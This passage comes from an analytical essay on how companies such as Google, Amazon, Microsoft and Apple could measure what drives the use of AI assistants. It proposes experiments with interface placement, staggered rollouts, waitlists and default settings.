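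| Share using the tool each week | Button in plain view | Button inside a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 4% |
| Better model | 12% | 5% |

With these numbers, a visible button adds six or seven percentage points and a better model adds one or two. To measure habit, Google could then move the button into the menu for some of the people who had the visible button and the current model. If 7% of them still used the tool three months later, compared with 4% of those who had always had it in the menu, the extra three points would be due to habit. To test design, Google could add the trial of personalised drafts described earlier as a fifth group.

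Ordinary staggered releases can do part of this. Suppose weekly use rises from 10% to 16% among people who get an upgrade in March, and from 10% to 13% over the same weeks among people who don't get it until June. The upgrade then accounts for about three of the six points, and advertising or general enthusiasm for AI accounts for the other three. This comparison works only if the company didn't give the upgrade to its keenest customers first.

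Amazon probably has the best data of this kind. It let people into Alexa+ over almost a year, and many who asked for it had to wait. Comparing those it had admitted with those still waiting would largely avoid the problem that early users are unusual, because both groups wanted the upgrade. Microsoft could make a smaller comparison using the limits it put on free Copilot features in November 2026. For a week, an organisation with 1,900 seats had them and a very similar one with 2,100 didn't. Comparing the two would show how quickly workers turn to another assistant when theirs becomes less dependable.

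Apple could use its new Siri app, which also offers ChatGPT, to measure directly how much the default affects which assistant people use. The app starts with Siri, and users have to press and hold the text box to switch (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Apple could start a random group with ChatGPT instead and compare how much the two groups use each assistant.

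In December 2026, Microsoft began selling Copilot to businesses that don't subscribe to Microsoft 365, according to *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365* (Hale, 2026). If a company without Outlook or Word buys Copilot, the reason can't be that it was already on the screen. But such a company may keep its mail and files where Copilot can't easily search them, so weak sales wouldn't prove that Copilot's main attraction had been that it was built into those apps.
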